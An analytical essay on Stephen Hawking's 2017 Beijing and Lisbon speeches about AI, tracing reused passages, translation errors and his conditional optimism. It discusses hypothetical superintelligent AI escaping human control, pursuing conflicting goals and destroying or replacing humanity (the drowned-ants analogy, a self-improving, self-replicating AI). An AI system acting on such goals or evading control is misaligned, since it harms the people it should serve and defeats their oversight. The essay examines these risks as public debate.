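# Stephen Hawking's conditional optimism about AI: the Beijing and Lisbon speeches of 2017

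## What Hawking had said about AI before 2017

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge who worked on black holes and the origin of the universe. In the last years of his life he also spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 he gave two recorded speeches about AI, one to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing on 27 April and one to the Web Summit, a technology conference, in Lisbon on 6 November. In both he called himself an optimist, described grave dangers and said that nobody could know the outcome. His position can fairly be called "conditional optimism" because he believed a good outcome was possible if people took certain precautions, but did not predict one. A common complaint is that the press reported Hawking's warnings and left out his hope. Judging that complaint requires knowing what he had said before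 2017, because he repeated much of it in these speeches.

Hawking was not an AI researcher, and his words on AI spread because he was famous. He made his name with hypotheses about the past, as Meyer (2018) wrote in *What the Late Stephen Hawking, Who Studied the Universe's Past, Said About Our Future*. When Hawking warned about AI in 2014, the computer scientist David Dowe, in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, thought the warning deserved a quick response because it came from someone so "high profile, able and credible". Dowe added that Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer little known to the public, had given a variant of the warning in 1967.

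Superintelligence means an AI system that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a talk in May 2015, Hawking explained how superintelligence might come about. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, placed the talk at a Google conference outside London. An unofficial transcript, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), matches the lines that CIO's *Zeitgeist 2015* (2015) reported at the time. Hawking said that there is no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a computer, and that evolution implies there is none between an earthworm's brain and a human's. He concluded that computers can, in principle, match or exceed human intelligence. He then drew on Irving Good's 1965 idea that a machine of superhuman intelligence could improve its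 own design, the improved machine could do the same, and so on.

The earthworm argument shows at most that computers could overtake people. Hawking's prediction that this would happen within the next hundred years rested on a separate assumption about how fast computers improve. The argument also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be hostile. Hawking's warning of danger depended on a further premise, that its goals might differ from human goals, and he told the Google audience that people would have to make sure they did not.

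### Prepared texts and reused passages

Hawking had motor neurone disease and could not speak. According to *History of Professor Hawking's voice synthesizer*, a tracheotomy took away his remaining speech, and in late 1985 Walt Waltosz of the company Words Plus gave him a program that let him write 10 to 15 words a minute and send them to a synthesiser. By 2014 he could write only about one word a minute, as Scientific American reported in *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*. A cursor moved continuously over the text on his screen, and he stopped it by twitching a cheek muscle, which a sensor on his glasses detected. That year Intel gave him faster software with a word predictor from the London firm SwiftKey that learned from his usage, so he had to type only a fifth of the characters.

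Hawking therefore had to compose even his answers in question-and-answer sessions. Before a talk at Caltech in 2008, the organisers sent him five questions in advance, and his friend the physicist Kip Thorne said that he needed several days to program the answers, according to Centauri Dreams' *Hawking and the Long Result* (2008). His *BBC Reith Lecture* (2016) begins with a note about its odd spelling, punctuation and grammar, which helped the synthesiser with pronunciation and timing. Many of the stray commas in his transcripts probably mark pauses.

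Hawking wrote slowly and reused good material. In September 2001 he told the German magazine *Focus* that genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show its effects, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He said this created a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. In December 2014 he repeated the comparison, with the same figures, to the Financial Times for its article *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

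The *Focus* interview was also an early case of the press misreporting his remarks on AI. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking: it's time for GM people*, led with the claim that humans should genetically engineer themselves to keep ahead of computers. The website KurzweilAI.net then asked Hawking for his original words. He had described a direct connection between brain and computer as urgent, and genetic engineering as a slower remedy. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, attributed the error to translation into German and back.

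### The two statements of 2014

In May 2014, Hawking published an article in The Independent about the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*. His three co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written a well-known AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI professionally, but the headline, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, named only Hawking.

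The four began by saying that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history. It might also be the last, they wrote, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They listed the risks from nearest to most distant, starting with weapons that choose their own targets, then an economy with "great wealth and great dislocation", and finally machines that could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons nobody understands. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

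The article ends with a complaint about the experts. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, the four wrote, people would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet the world was treating AI more or less this way. They argued that humanity was facing "potentially the best or worst thing" in its history, and that almost nobody outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem. Announcing the article at Cambridge, Moss (2014) accurately described it as a call for more research on AI's possible risks.

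The BBC interview of December 2014 was shorter and much more widely reported. It coincided with the launch of Intel's new communication system for him. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* says he was asked about the revamp of his communication technology, which used a basic form of AI. A reply by an AI expert, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, says he was asked how far engineers had come towards creating AI. In both accounts, Hawking brought up the possibility that AI might wipe people out without being asked about it.

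In 2014, Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI that already existed, one of which completed his words as he wrote, had "proved very useful". *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), which AFP published with a fuller version of the quotation, shows that he then added a warning, that developing "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". By "full" he meant AI that could match or surpass humans. He thought such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that people could not compete because their evolution is slow. His argument does not depend on the AI being malicious.

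The 2014 sentence includes "could" but lacks the "unless" of the newspaper article seven months earlier. Hawking named no precaution that would avert the end, at least in the words that the BBC and AFP quoted. A reader who knew only this interview would have had good reason to think him a pessimist about advanced AI, despite his praise for word prediction. For a more hopeful view, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Hawking later worked Carpenter's words about not knowing whether AI would help or destroy us into his Beijing speech, as the bilingual text published under the title *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech") shows.

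### From the open letter to the Cambridge speech

Less than six weeks after the interview, Hawking signed a much milder document. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter calling for research to make AI systems do what people want them to do. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and lists Hawking among the centre's advisers who had signed. Other signatories included people who were building the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. Its sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence is nearly identical to the one in the 2014 article.

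In his Google talk of May 2015, Hawking repeated most of that article, much of it word for word, but made some small changes. The article had predicted wealth and dislocation, whereas the talk described AI bringing "both great prosperity and equality". He said the neglect of research was "now changing", and credited the open letter among other things. He also dropped the "potentially" of 2014 from the best-or-worst sentence, giving it its lasting form. The advent of superintelligent AI, he said, would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", so people should plan ahead.

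He returned to the sentence in October 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit and also complained about how the media reported him. This time he hedged, saying that human-level AI was "likely to be" the best or the worst thing and that nobody who claimed to know when it would arrive deserved trust, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He wrote that the real risk was competence, in an answer that Sulleyman (2017) quoted in *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but if an anthill stands where the water will rise, the ants drown. A superintelligence with goals unlike ours could treat people the same way. Unlike the evolutionary race he had described to the BBC, this explanation of the danger suggests a remedy, which is to get the goals right.

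On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a £10 million research centre shared by four universities, as the University of Cambridge reported in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The transcript of his speech, *LCFI Launch* (2016), is just over 400 words long and is his most compact statement of his view. He devotes about ninety words to the benefits, saying that AI might help undo the damage industry has done to nature and that people would surely aim to end disease and poverty. He devotes about sixty-five to the dangers, including autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", economic disruption and, in the future, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. He then says that powerful AI will turn out to be either the best thing that has ever happened to humanity or the worst, and adds,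 "We do not yet know which."

Taken literally, this means that AI's effect will be enormous, and either good or bad. It rules out, without argument, a middling result with some gains and some harm. Hawking had said this about superintelligent AI in May 2015, when an extreme outcome was easier to believe because of the kind of AI he meant, but in Cambridge he said it about "powerful AI", which could cover much more. He joked that he was glad someone had listened to his 2014 call, and he described the new centre's research as crucial for civilisation and the human species, but he did not call himself an optimist.

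### "I'm an optimist"

Hawking had used that phrase before, mostly in contexts that had little to do with AI. In an interview that Sciencing, in *The One Thing Humans Must Do To Avoid Extinction*, dates to 2001, he doubted that the human race would survive another thousand years unless it spread into space. He then said "I'm an optimist" and promised that we would reach the stars, as Machine Design recounted in *A brief future of time*. In a 2010 video for Big Think, he warned of great dangers to the human race, again called himself an optimist, and said that people had only to get through the next two centuries. That year, a commentator at CBS News read this combination of warning and optimism as long-term thinking rather than gloom.

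The 2015 Google talk is the exception, a speech about AI that ends with the phrase. Even there, Hawking's optimism was about life and intelligence in the universe at large. He called himself an optimist who did not believe in boundaries, hoped for billions of years of flourishing life, and then described the future as a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it. He asked his listeners to make sure that wisdom won, which implies that it might lose.

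On 7 January 2016, at the recording of his Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, someone asked Hawking whether the world would end naturally or whether people would destroy it first. He answered that most of the threats now came from science and technology, and named nuclear war, global warming and genetically engineered viruses, according to R&D World's *Hawking: Threats to Human Survival Likely from New Science* (2016). He said that disaster on Earth was nearly certain within one to ten thousand years. People should have settled in space by then, but would not do so for at least a century, so "we have to be very careful in this period". He concluded that people would not stop making progress, so they had to recognise the dangers and control them: "I'm an optimist, and I believe we can."

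The answer, as the press quoted it, does not mention AI, but the reporter recalled Hawking's earlier warnings about it in BBC News' *Hawking: Humans at risk of lethal 'own goal'* (2016). Much of the answer's wording was old. The Financial Times had printed the same threats and the same near certainty in December 2014, with no line about being an optimist after them.

Hawking used the phrase again in March 2017, seven weeks before Beijing, when he spoke to *The Times* on receiving the Honorary Freedom of the City of London. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising* noted the occasion. He said that evolution had made humans aggressive, and that with modern technology this aggression might destroy everyone through nuclear or biological war. HuffPost UK listed climate change and AI among the threats he discussed. He said people had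 to spot such dangers sooner, which might require some form of world government, but warned that such a government could turn tyrannical. "All this may sound a bit doom-laden but I am an optimist," he said, in the version printed in the Washington Examiner's *Stephen Hawking floats a 'world government' to protect humanity from dangerous tech* (2017).

By then Hawking had almost made a habit of listing the ways humanity might perish and then calling himself an optimist. What he meant by optimism changed, though. At the Reith recording he believed that people *can* control the dangers, which is conditional optimism in its plainest form. He told *The Times* that the human race "will rise to meet these challenges", which is a forecast, and the newspapers that quoted it gave no reason for it.

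## The Beijing speech of April 2017

Hawking opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing by video on Thursday 27 April 2017. People there were thinking more about AI than the internet, according to *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. Another CGTN report put the expected attendance at 40,000, with 500 exhibitors. Many in the audience worked in China's technology industry, whose companies were spending heavily to compete with Western rivals in AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stephen Hawking's question to China* (2017). His audience could therefore act on what he said, and late in the speech he asked them to recognise their influence over future research.

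The Intellectual (*Zhishifenzi*), an online magazine founded by three Chinese scholars, published the full English text eight days later, with a Chinese translation and his answers to eight questions. The English text is probably the script for his synthesiser, because it sometimes spells "lives" as "lyves" and writes some years out in words. At one point Hawking asks whether "days topic outcomes" are possible. A Computerworld reporter heard "dystopic" when the same video was shown at the conference's Sydney edition (*Stephen Hawking: Humanity could be 'infinitely helped' by AI — or destroyed by it*, 2017). The Chinese translator seems to have worked from the misspelling, because in the Chinese version he asks whether such topics might become reality.

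### What Hawking said, in order

Hawking began by repeating, almost word for word, his statement in Cambridge that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He added that people should do all they can to make AI benefit them and their environment. Then he suggested that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and focus research on making AI benefit society as well as on making it more capable. In English this sounds like a call to reflect, but in the Chinese translation he suggests that scientific research should pause.

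He then compared brains with computers, said nobody could know whether AI would help or destroy us, and worried that clever machines would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". He also repeated his 2014 fear of an AI that redesigns itself ever faster. Part of that process is now under way. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

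Hawking next described the open letter of January 2015, which he called "informative, but not alarmist", and reviewed AI researchers' progress in speech recognition, translation, walking robots and other fields. He said that even small improvements were now worth large sums, and that this drew more investment into research.

Hawking divided concerns about AI into short-term and long-term. In the short term, a self-driving car might have to choose between a small risk of a major accident and a high probability of a minor one. Governments would have to decide whether to ban autonomous weapons and, if they did not, who should be blamed when the weapons went wrong. He also mentioned surveillance and jobs. The main long-term concern was losing control to superintelligences that do not act as humans wish. He said existing tools could not solve this problem, naming reinforcement learning, which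 trains a system by rewarding it, and simple utility functions, which score the outcomes a system should aim for. He gave no argument for this claim, the most technical in the speech.

The darkest part of the speech followed a paragraph on the benefits of AI. Hawking said that success in creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". He then recalled his 2014 sentence about the end of the human race, which he had given the BBC without any such condition. In 2014 he had also described a different danger, an AI that outpaced human evolution, while in Beijing his example was "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons".

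Hawking then moved from weapons to nuclear war. Nine countries had roughly 14,000 nuclear weapons between them, and smoke from the fires these would start could bring on a small ice age, ruin the world's food supply and kill most people on Earth. He said scientists bore a special responsibility because they had invented these weapons and then found the effects to be worse than they first thought, a lesson he left his listeners to apply to AI.

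He then said, "I may have possibly frightened you all here today, with talk of doom," and apologised. The rest of the speech was calmer. He discussed treaties and open letters, the new research centre in Cambridge, a European Parliament report on robots, and science education for young people. He ended by telling the audience that they were pioneers on the threshold of a brave new world, which he called "an exciting, if precarious place to be".

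The speech has 17 paragraphs, not counting the closing thanks. The table sorts each by the subject that takes up most of its words. "Remedies" includes anything Hawking said people were doing, or ought to do, to get a good result.

| Main subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | 7, 11 | 2 |
| Dangers | 4, 8, 9, 12 | 4 |
| Remedies | 2, 5, 10, 13 to 17 | 8 |
| Good and bad outcomes together | 1, 3 | 2 |
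| Progress in AI research | 6 | 1 |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Paragraph 3 ends with lost jobs and could count as danger. Paragraph 14, about the Cambridge centre, includes the line about being an optimist and could count as benefit. Moving both gives five paragraphs of danger, three of benefit and seven of remedy. On either count, remedies get the most room and benefits the least. But the remedies were the least quotable part of the speech, and their longest paragraph is about the European Parliament.

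Most of the praise for AI came from earlier sources. Paragraph 7 matches, almost word for word, a passage that Computerworld quoted from the 2015 open letter, and Hawking had already said nearly all of paragraph 11 in Cambridge. He also said twice that AI might help undo the damage industry had done to nature. Near the end he referred to what he had said "just now" about education, although he had not mentioned education before, so that passage probably came from another talk. These signs of reuse matter for a close reading because two of the speech's best-known sentences also came from elsewhere.

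### Helped, sidelined or destroyed

The three-outcome sentence comes at the end of a short argument, which runs like this:

1. There is no real difference between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve.
2. Therefore computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.
3. "But we don't know."
4. Therefore we cannot know whether AI will help us "infinitely", ignore us and leave us "side-lined", or "conceivably" destroy us.

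Step 2 claims that a computer can match human intelligence and that it can exceed it. The first claim follows from step 1, because a computer that can achieve whatever a brain can would match human intelligence. The second doesn't, because exceeding human intelligence would require a computer to do something no human brain can do, which step 1, taken literally, rules out. The argument therefore needs the further premise that human brains are not the upper limit. Hawking supplied it in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), published seven months after his death. He pointed out that humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than they do in a human brain. This premise makes the step sound, but doesn't establish when such a computer will exist or whether anyone will build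 it.

Step 3 is incomplete because Hawking did not say what we don't know. The sentence originally came from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, in the 2014 BBC article. Carpenter said that we cannot quite know what will happen "if a machine exceeds our own intelligence", and drew the conclusion about the three outcomes from that. The gap is there because Hawking repeated Carpenter's conclusion without mentioning machines that exceed our intelligence.

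Carpenter's version is a better argument. People have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, so they cannot predict from experience how it would treat them. Even so, "cannot know" is too strong. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can predict fairly safely who will win. The people who build an AI system also have some influence over its goals. Hawking's remedies depend on this, because research into controlling AI would be pointless if nobody could learn anything about the result in advance. The sentence makes most sense if "cannot know" means "cannot know yet", which agrees with the opening of the speech, where he said we do not yet know whether AI will be the best or the worst thing.

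He gave no probabilities for the three outcomes. The only hint of their likelihood is the word "conceivably", which applies only to destruction and makes it sound the least likely. Carpenter, who chose the word, was betting that AI would be a positive force. The Chinese translation replaced it with *hen keneng*, "very likely". Anyone who read only the Chinese was therefore told that Hawking thought AI might help us without limit, might scorn and sideline us, or would very likely destroy us.

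The middle outcome, being ignored and side-lined, is the hardest to picture. Superintelligent machines might leave people alone, which would disappoint anyone hoping for new cures but would not hurt them. "Side-lined" suggests something worse, that people would survive but no longer make the decisions that matter. Hawking's Reddit comparison with ants, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, is a reason to doubt that being ignored would be safe, because the engineer in it floods an anthill while ignoring the ants. A superintelligence that needed land or energy for its own projects could likewise destroy the people living there without giving them any thought, which is Hawking's third outcome.

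Taken literally, the three outcomes do not fit with "either the best thing, or the worst". If humanity lived on without much influence, that would be neither the best thing in its history nor the worst, because extinction would be worse. The comparison with ants could reconcile the two sentences if indifference always ends in destruction, which would leave only two outcomes, but Hawking did not argue this in Beijing. He probably put his own sentence and Carpenter's into one speech without checking that they agreed. Carpenter's is more careful, because it leaves room for a result between triumph and catastrophe.

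### Can a computer do what a brain does?

The whole argument depends on step 1, which Hawking returned to when he took questions. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, asked him whether the soul might exist in some quantum form or in a higher dimension. Hawking replied that computers' victories at chess and Go showed, contrary to "the opinion of my colleague Roger Penrose", that there was no essential difference between a brain and a computer. He called the soul a Christian concept, linked to an afterlife that he considered a fairy story.

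Chess and Go are weak evidence for such a general claim. They show that computers can beat people at two games with fixed rules, and a program may win without doing anything that resembles human thought. Hawking gave a better argument in chapter 7 of *Brief Answers*. He reasoned that if complicated chemical molecules can make humans intelligent, then equally complicated electronic circuits can make computers "act in an intelligent way". This argument does not depend on how well any particular program plays, but it assumes that intelligence comes from how complicated the brain's parts are and not from some other property of living tissue.

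Penrose, an Oxford mathematical physicist, denies that assumption. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can still see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician cannot just be following those rules. Since a computer program is a set of formal rules, he concluded that no program can reproduce mathematical insight. Critics usually reply that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. If a mathematician's own thinking follows some very complicated set of rules, the mathematician cannot be certain that they are consistent, and so cannot see that the statement is true, as Penrose's argument requires. Hawking evidently admired the theorem, whatever he thought of Penrose's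 use of it. Two questions later, when a Stanford physicist asked him which human achievements he would describe to aliens on the back of an envelope, he chose Gödel's theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem.

Mark Bishop, an AI expert who served on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had used Penrose's argument against Hawking in 2014 in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, his reply to the BBC interview. He added two arguments of a different kind. One was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program correctly answers questions about Chinese stories although nothing in the process understands Chinese. The other, which Bishop calls Dancing with Pixies, was an argument that if a robot had conscious sensations, countless consciousnesses would have to exist everywhere, even in a cup of tea. He argued that anyone who finds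 that absurd should also reject the idea of conscious machines.

Even if both of these arguments succeed, they show only that a computer lacks understanding and experience, whereas step 1 concerns what a computer can *achieve*. In Searle's story, the program answers questions correctly without understanding them. In the speech, Hawking described intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and a machine could have this ability to a superhuman degree without understanding or experiencing anything. Such a machine could still take people's jobs or make decisions on their behalf. It could also harm people while pursuing some other goal, as in the example of the drowned ants. Hawking's warning that AI might develop "a will of its own" sounds like a claim about inner life, but a system without one would still be dangerous if it steadily pursued a goal that conflicted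 with ours.

Penrose's argument is harder to set aside in this way, because proving theorems is an achievement. If it is sound, human mathematicians can reach results that programs cannot, and step 1 is false as it stands. That would weaken Hawking's conclusion only slightly, because a machine could fall short of humans in one kind of mathematical insight and still surpass them in engineering, strategy and persuasion. Bishop granted that AI might threaten human existence without becoming more intelligent than people. He worried that badly designed autonomous weapons, pitted against each other, could rapidly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. Hawking, who disagreed with him about minds, also thought autonomous weapons were a serious danger.

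### "At heart an optimist" and "not so sure"

Hawking referred to his own optimism twice in Beijing, and the two passages point in different directions. The better-known one comes late in the speech, after his account of the Cambridge centre. People were aware of the dangers, he said, "but I am at heart an optimist", and he believed that the potential benefits of creating intelligence were huge. At the centre's opening he had said only that the potential benefits were huge, and for Beijing he added the remark about optimism. The addition makes the sentence warmer but adds little to its content, because a pessimist could also believe that the potential benefits were huge.

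The other passage comes ten paragraphs earlier, after Hawking raises the fear that AI will redesign itself, and its clauses are scrambled in the published English. He says that although he is well known as an optimist about the human race, others believe that humans can control the rate of technology "for a decently long time" and that AI will fulfil its potential to solve many of the world's problems. Then he says, "I am not so sure." The "although" makes no sense there, because it contrasts his optimism with a belief that is also optimistic. The Chinese translation orders the clauses sensibly, saying that many people believe this but he is not certain, although he has always been optimistic about humanity. Computerworld took him to mean much the same when it covered the Sydney screening.

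The "others" are Carpenter again. He had told the BBC that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time", and that it would realise its potential to solve many of the world's problems. The BBC had set this optimism against Hawking's warning, and Hawking now rejected it almost phrase by phrase. He also adopted Carpenter's uncertain remark from the same article, without naming him in either case. The line about clever machines destroying millions of jobs comes from that article too, in the BBC's own words.

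The two passages are compatible only because the first claims no more than that the potential benefits are huge, which someone can believe while doubting that people will ever get them. The "unless" before the 2014 sentence and the paragraphs about remedies make the speech as a whole conditionally optimistic. Hawking expressed the same attitude more briefly in his last answer to the audience, when the musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked whether humanity faced any insoluble problems of its own that could lead to extinction. He listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, and said, "These are all solvable, but so far have not been." He did not mention AI, though in his previous answer he had said that people must make sure they control it.

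Chapter 9 of *Brief Answers*, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", reuses much of the Beijing speech and confirms how the scrambled passage should read. There Hawking reports what others believe, then says that he is not so sure, although he is well known as an optimist about the human race. A page with the same title on the University of Science and Technology of China's website copies the chapter, including the misprint "reas" for "areas", so it is not independent evidence for this reading.

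Several changes from the speech affect the chapter's mood. The chapter omits the passage on nuclear arsenals and nuclear winter, the apology, and the mention of millions of destroyed jobs. It replaces them with the line from Hawking's 2015 talk about automation bringing prosperity and equality. But it also omits "I am at heart an optimist." The sentence that contained those words now goes straight from the potential dangers to the hope of repairing the natural world, so the chapter's only remaining mention of Hawking's optimism is the one that introduces a doubt.

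Hawking expresses hope again in chapter 10, which is about the future in general. He repeats the three-outcome sentence and follows it immediately with the one he spoke in Lisbon in November 2017, calling himself an optimist and saying he believes that we can create AI for the good of the world. Readers who stop at the end of the AI chapter will miss this optimism. The New York Journal of Books, reviewing *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, found that the writing occasionally undercut his claim to be an ardent optimist, though the reviewer had in mind threats such as global warming and nuclear war.

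Hawking may not have made these cuts himself. According to the publisher's note, his colleagues, family and estate helped complete the book after his death, using his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. His daughter Lucy wrote in the afterword that collecting his recent writings had been his idea, and that she wished he could have seen the final version.

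## The Lisbon speech of November 2017

On 6 November 2017, Hawking spoke by video at the opening night of the Web Summit in Lisbon. Feedzai, which uses AI to prevent fraud, had invited him. Its chief executive, Nuno Sebastião, introduced him with Paddy Cosgrave, who ran the conference. *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017), the organisers' press release as published by Startup Reporter, puts the audience in the Altice Arena at 15,000. The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity* gives 60,000, which is roughly the attendance at the whole conference. Sebastião was campaigning for an AI code of ethics that would commit developers to fair and verifiable systems, and Hawking's remarks about good practice suited that campaign.

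The full script of the Beijing speech survives, but no full text of the Lisbon speech seems to exist. The organisers' press release quoted Hawking on the benefits of AI and on his optimism, but left out his account of the dangers. The journalist Lucy Ingham quoted him at much greater length, including on the dangers, in *The Rise of Powerful AI*, an article published in the magazine Factor the month he died. She linked the extracts with her own summaries, so her article may omit some of what he said.

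The reports differ on the speech's best-known sentence. Ingham quotes Hawking as believing that "we can create AI for the world", whereas the organisers and The Irish Times give "for the good of the world". The longer wording is almost certainly right, because it also appears in Hawking's last book. The difference matters a little, since "AI for the world" could just mean AI that everyone can use. Evolving Science, a science news site, printed a looser version that reads like a reporter's notes. In it, Hawking says that AI can work in harmony with us "but we have to be aware of the risks".

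### What changed after Beijing

Hawking repeated much of his earlier material, including the sentence about being helped, sidelined or destroyed by AI, the fear for millions of jobs, and the closing words about a brave new world. The table compares the passages that changed most.

| Subject | Beijing, April | Lisbon, November |
|---|---|---|
| How badly success in AI might turn out | It "could also be the last" event in our civilisation's history | It could be the biggest event, "or the worst. We just don't know" |
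| An AI with a will of its own | Its will conflicts with ours | Its will conflicts with ours "and which could destroy us" |
| People misusing AI | Autonomous weapons, surveillance | Autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" |
| Nuclear war | A long passage, followed by an apology | Absent from the reports |
| Controlling AI | Existing tools are "inadequate" | "Best practice and effective management" |
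| Optimism | "At heart an optimist", because the potential benefits are huge | An optimist who believes we can create good AI, and lists what that requires |

Replacing "last" with "worst" makes the warning milder, because people might survive the worst event in the history of their civilisation. But Hawking did not rule out extinction. He kept "conceivably destroyed" and added the words about a hostile will that could destroy us, which he had not used in Beijing. He also brought back the line about the few oppressing the many from his 2016 speech at the University of Cambridge.

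The new wording also fills the gap that "But we don't know" left in the Beijing argument, because in Lisbon "We just don't know" directly follows "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, or the worst". Hawking also added that there is "unlimited potential for what the human mind can learn and develop" before concluding that computers can exceed human intelligence. This addition works against his conclusion, because an unlimited mind would be harder to surpass.

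In Ingham's extracts, Hawking also spends more words on AI's dangers (about 95) than on its benefits (about 60), whereas in Cambridge a year earlier he had given the benefits more room. Most of the rest of the extracts is about what people should do. He told his listeners that they were "influencers" who had to make scientists' ideas work, and asked them to think about AI's benefit to society as well as its capability. He also said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do, for the benefit of humanity". The last five words are new since Beijing. They add a separate requirement, because an AI could do exactly what a dictator wanted without benefiting humanity.

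### The conditions attached to the optimism

Hawking called himself an optimist and said that AI could work in harmony with humans. To achieve this, he said, "we simply need to be aware of the dangers". People would also have to work out what those dangers were, follow the best practice they could in managing AI, and prepare "well in advance" for its consequences.

People who call themselves optimists may mean that they are hopeful by temperament, largely regardless of the evidence. They may be predicting that things will probably go well. Or they may be claiming that things can go well if people do what is needed, which is conditional optimism.

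Hawking's words in Lisbon read as a statement of possibility rather than a forecast. He said that we *can* create AI for the good of the world, and he had already said that nobody knows how it will turn out. He had been willing to make a forecast in March, in his interview with *The Times*. In the reported parts of the Lisbon speech, he did use "will" about the benefits. But when he said "We will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty", he predicted an attempt and left open whether it would succeed.

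The conditional reading fits much better. In *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, Detrick (2017) paraphrased him that way for Fortune, writing that he was optimistic "as long as we watch our backs". Earlier in the speech, Hawking set a related condition when he said that AI could be the worst event in our civilisation's history unless we learn how to "prepare for, and avoid," the potential risks. In Beijing he had spoken only of avoiding them. To prepare for a risk is to recognise that some of the harm may come anyway, as it might with lost jobs.

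Still, believing that success is possible under certain conditions doesn't make someone an optimist, because a pessimist could agree that we can create good AI if we prepare well in advance but expect that we won't. By calling himself an optimist, Hawking implied that he was either hopeful by temperament or expected people to do what he asked. He had long called himself an optimist about subjects as different as space travel and world government, which suggests temperament. In the reported speech, he gave hardly any reason to expect that people would meet the conditions, beyond saying that "perhaps" some of those listening already had solutions.

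The word "simply" is open to a more serious objection. "We simply need to prepare" suggests that preparation is enough, as well as necessary. But in April Hawking had said that researchers still had to "find and validate a robust solution to the control problem". If no such solution exists, a company could follow all the best practice available and still lose control of its system.

In Hawking's defence, "simply" can mean that a list is short without meaning that its items are easy, as when someone says a dieter simply needs to eat less. Preparing well in advance could also include doing the missing research. He admitted that AI poses "many questions", and elsewhere in the speech he spoke of eliminating its dangers only "as far as possible". So the two speeches can be reconciled. But the objection is right about the impression he gave. Someone who knew only the published extracts from Lisbon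 would think the main thing lacking was careful management, and would not learn that Hawking himself considered the central technical problem unsolved.

### The Wired interview

A few days before the Web Summit, newspapers reported that Hawking had told Wired magazine, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether". According to IBTimes UK's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'replace humans altogether'*, he reasoned that people design computer viruses, so someone will design an AI that "improves and replicates itself". He said this would be a new form of life that outperforms humans. A longer excerpt, which the technology site Slashdot posted on 1 December, has only "replicates itself". The shorter wording weakens the argument, because an AI that copied itself without improving would not obviously overtake humans. In the excerpt, Hawking also says that "we need to move forward" with AI while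 being mindful of its "very real dangers", a phrase he used in Lisbon as well.

Fortune reported Hawking's fear as a prediction. In *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, Price (2017) wrote that Hawking thinks robots will one day "actually replace humanity completely", and Detrick repeated the claim four days later when discussing the interview alongside the Lisbon speech. Such a prediction would be hard to reconcile with a belief that AI can work in harmony with us. But Hawking said "fear" and "may", and a person can fear an outcome while believing it can be prevented. In that sense, the interview and the speech are consistent.

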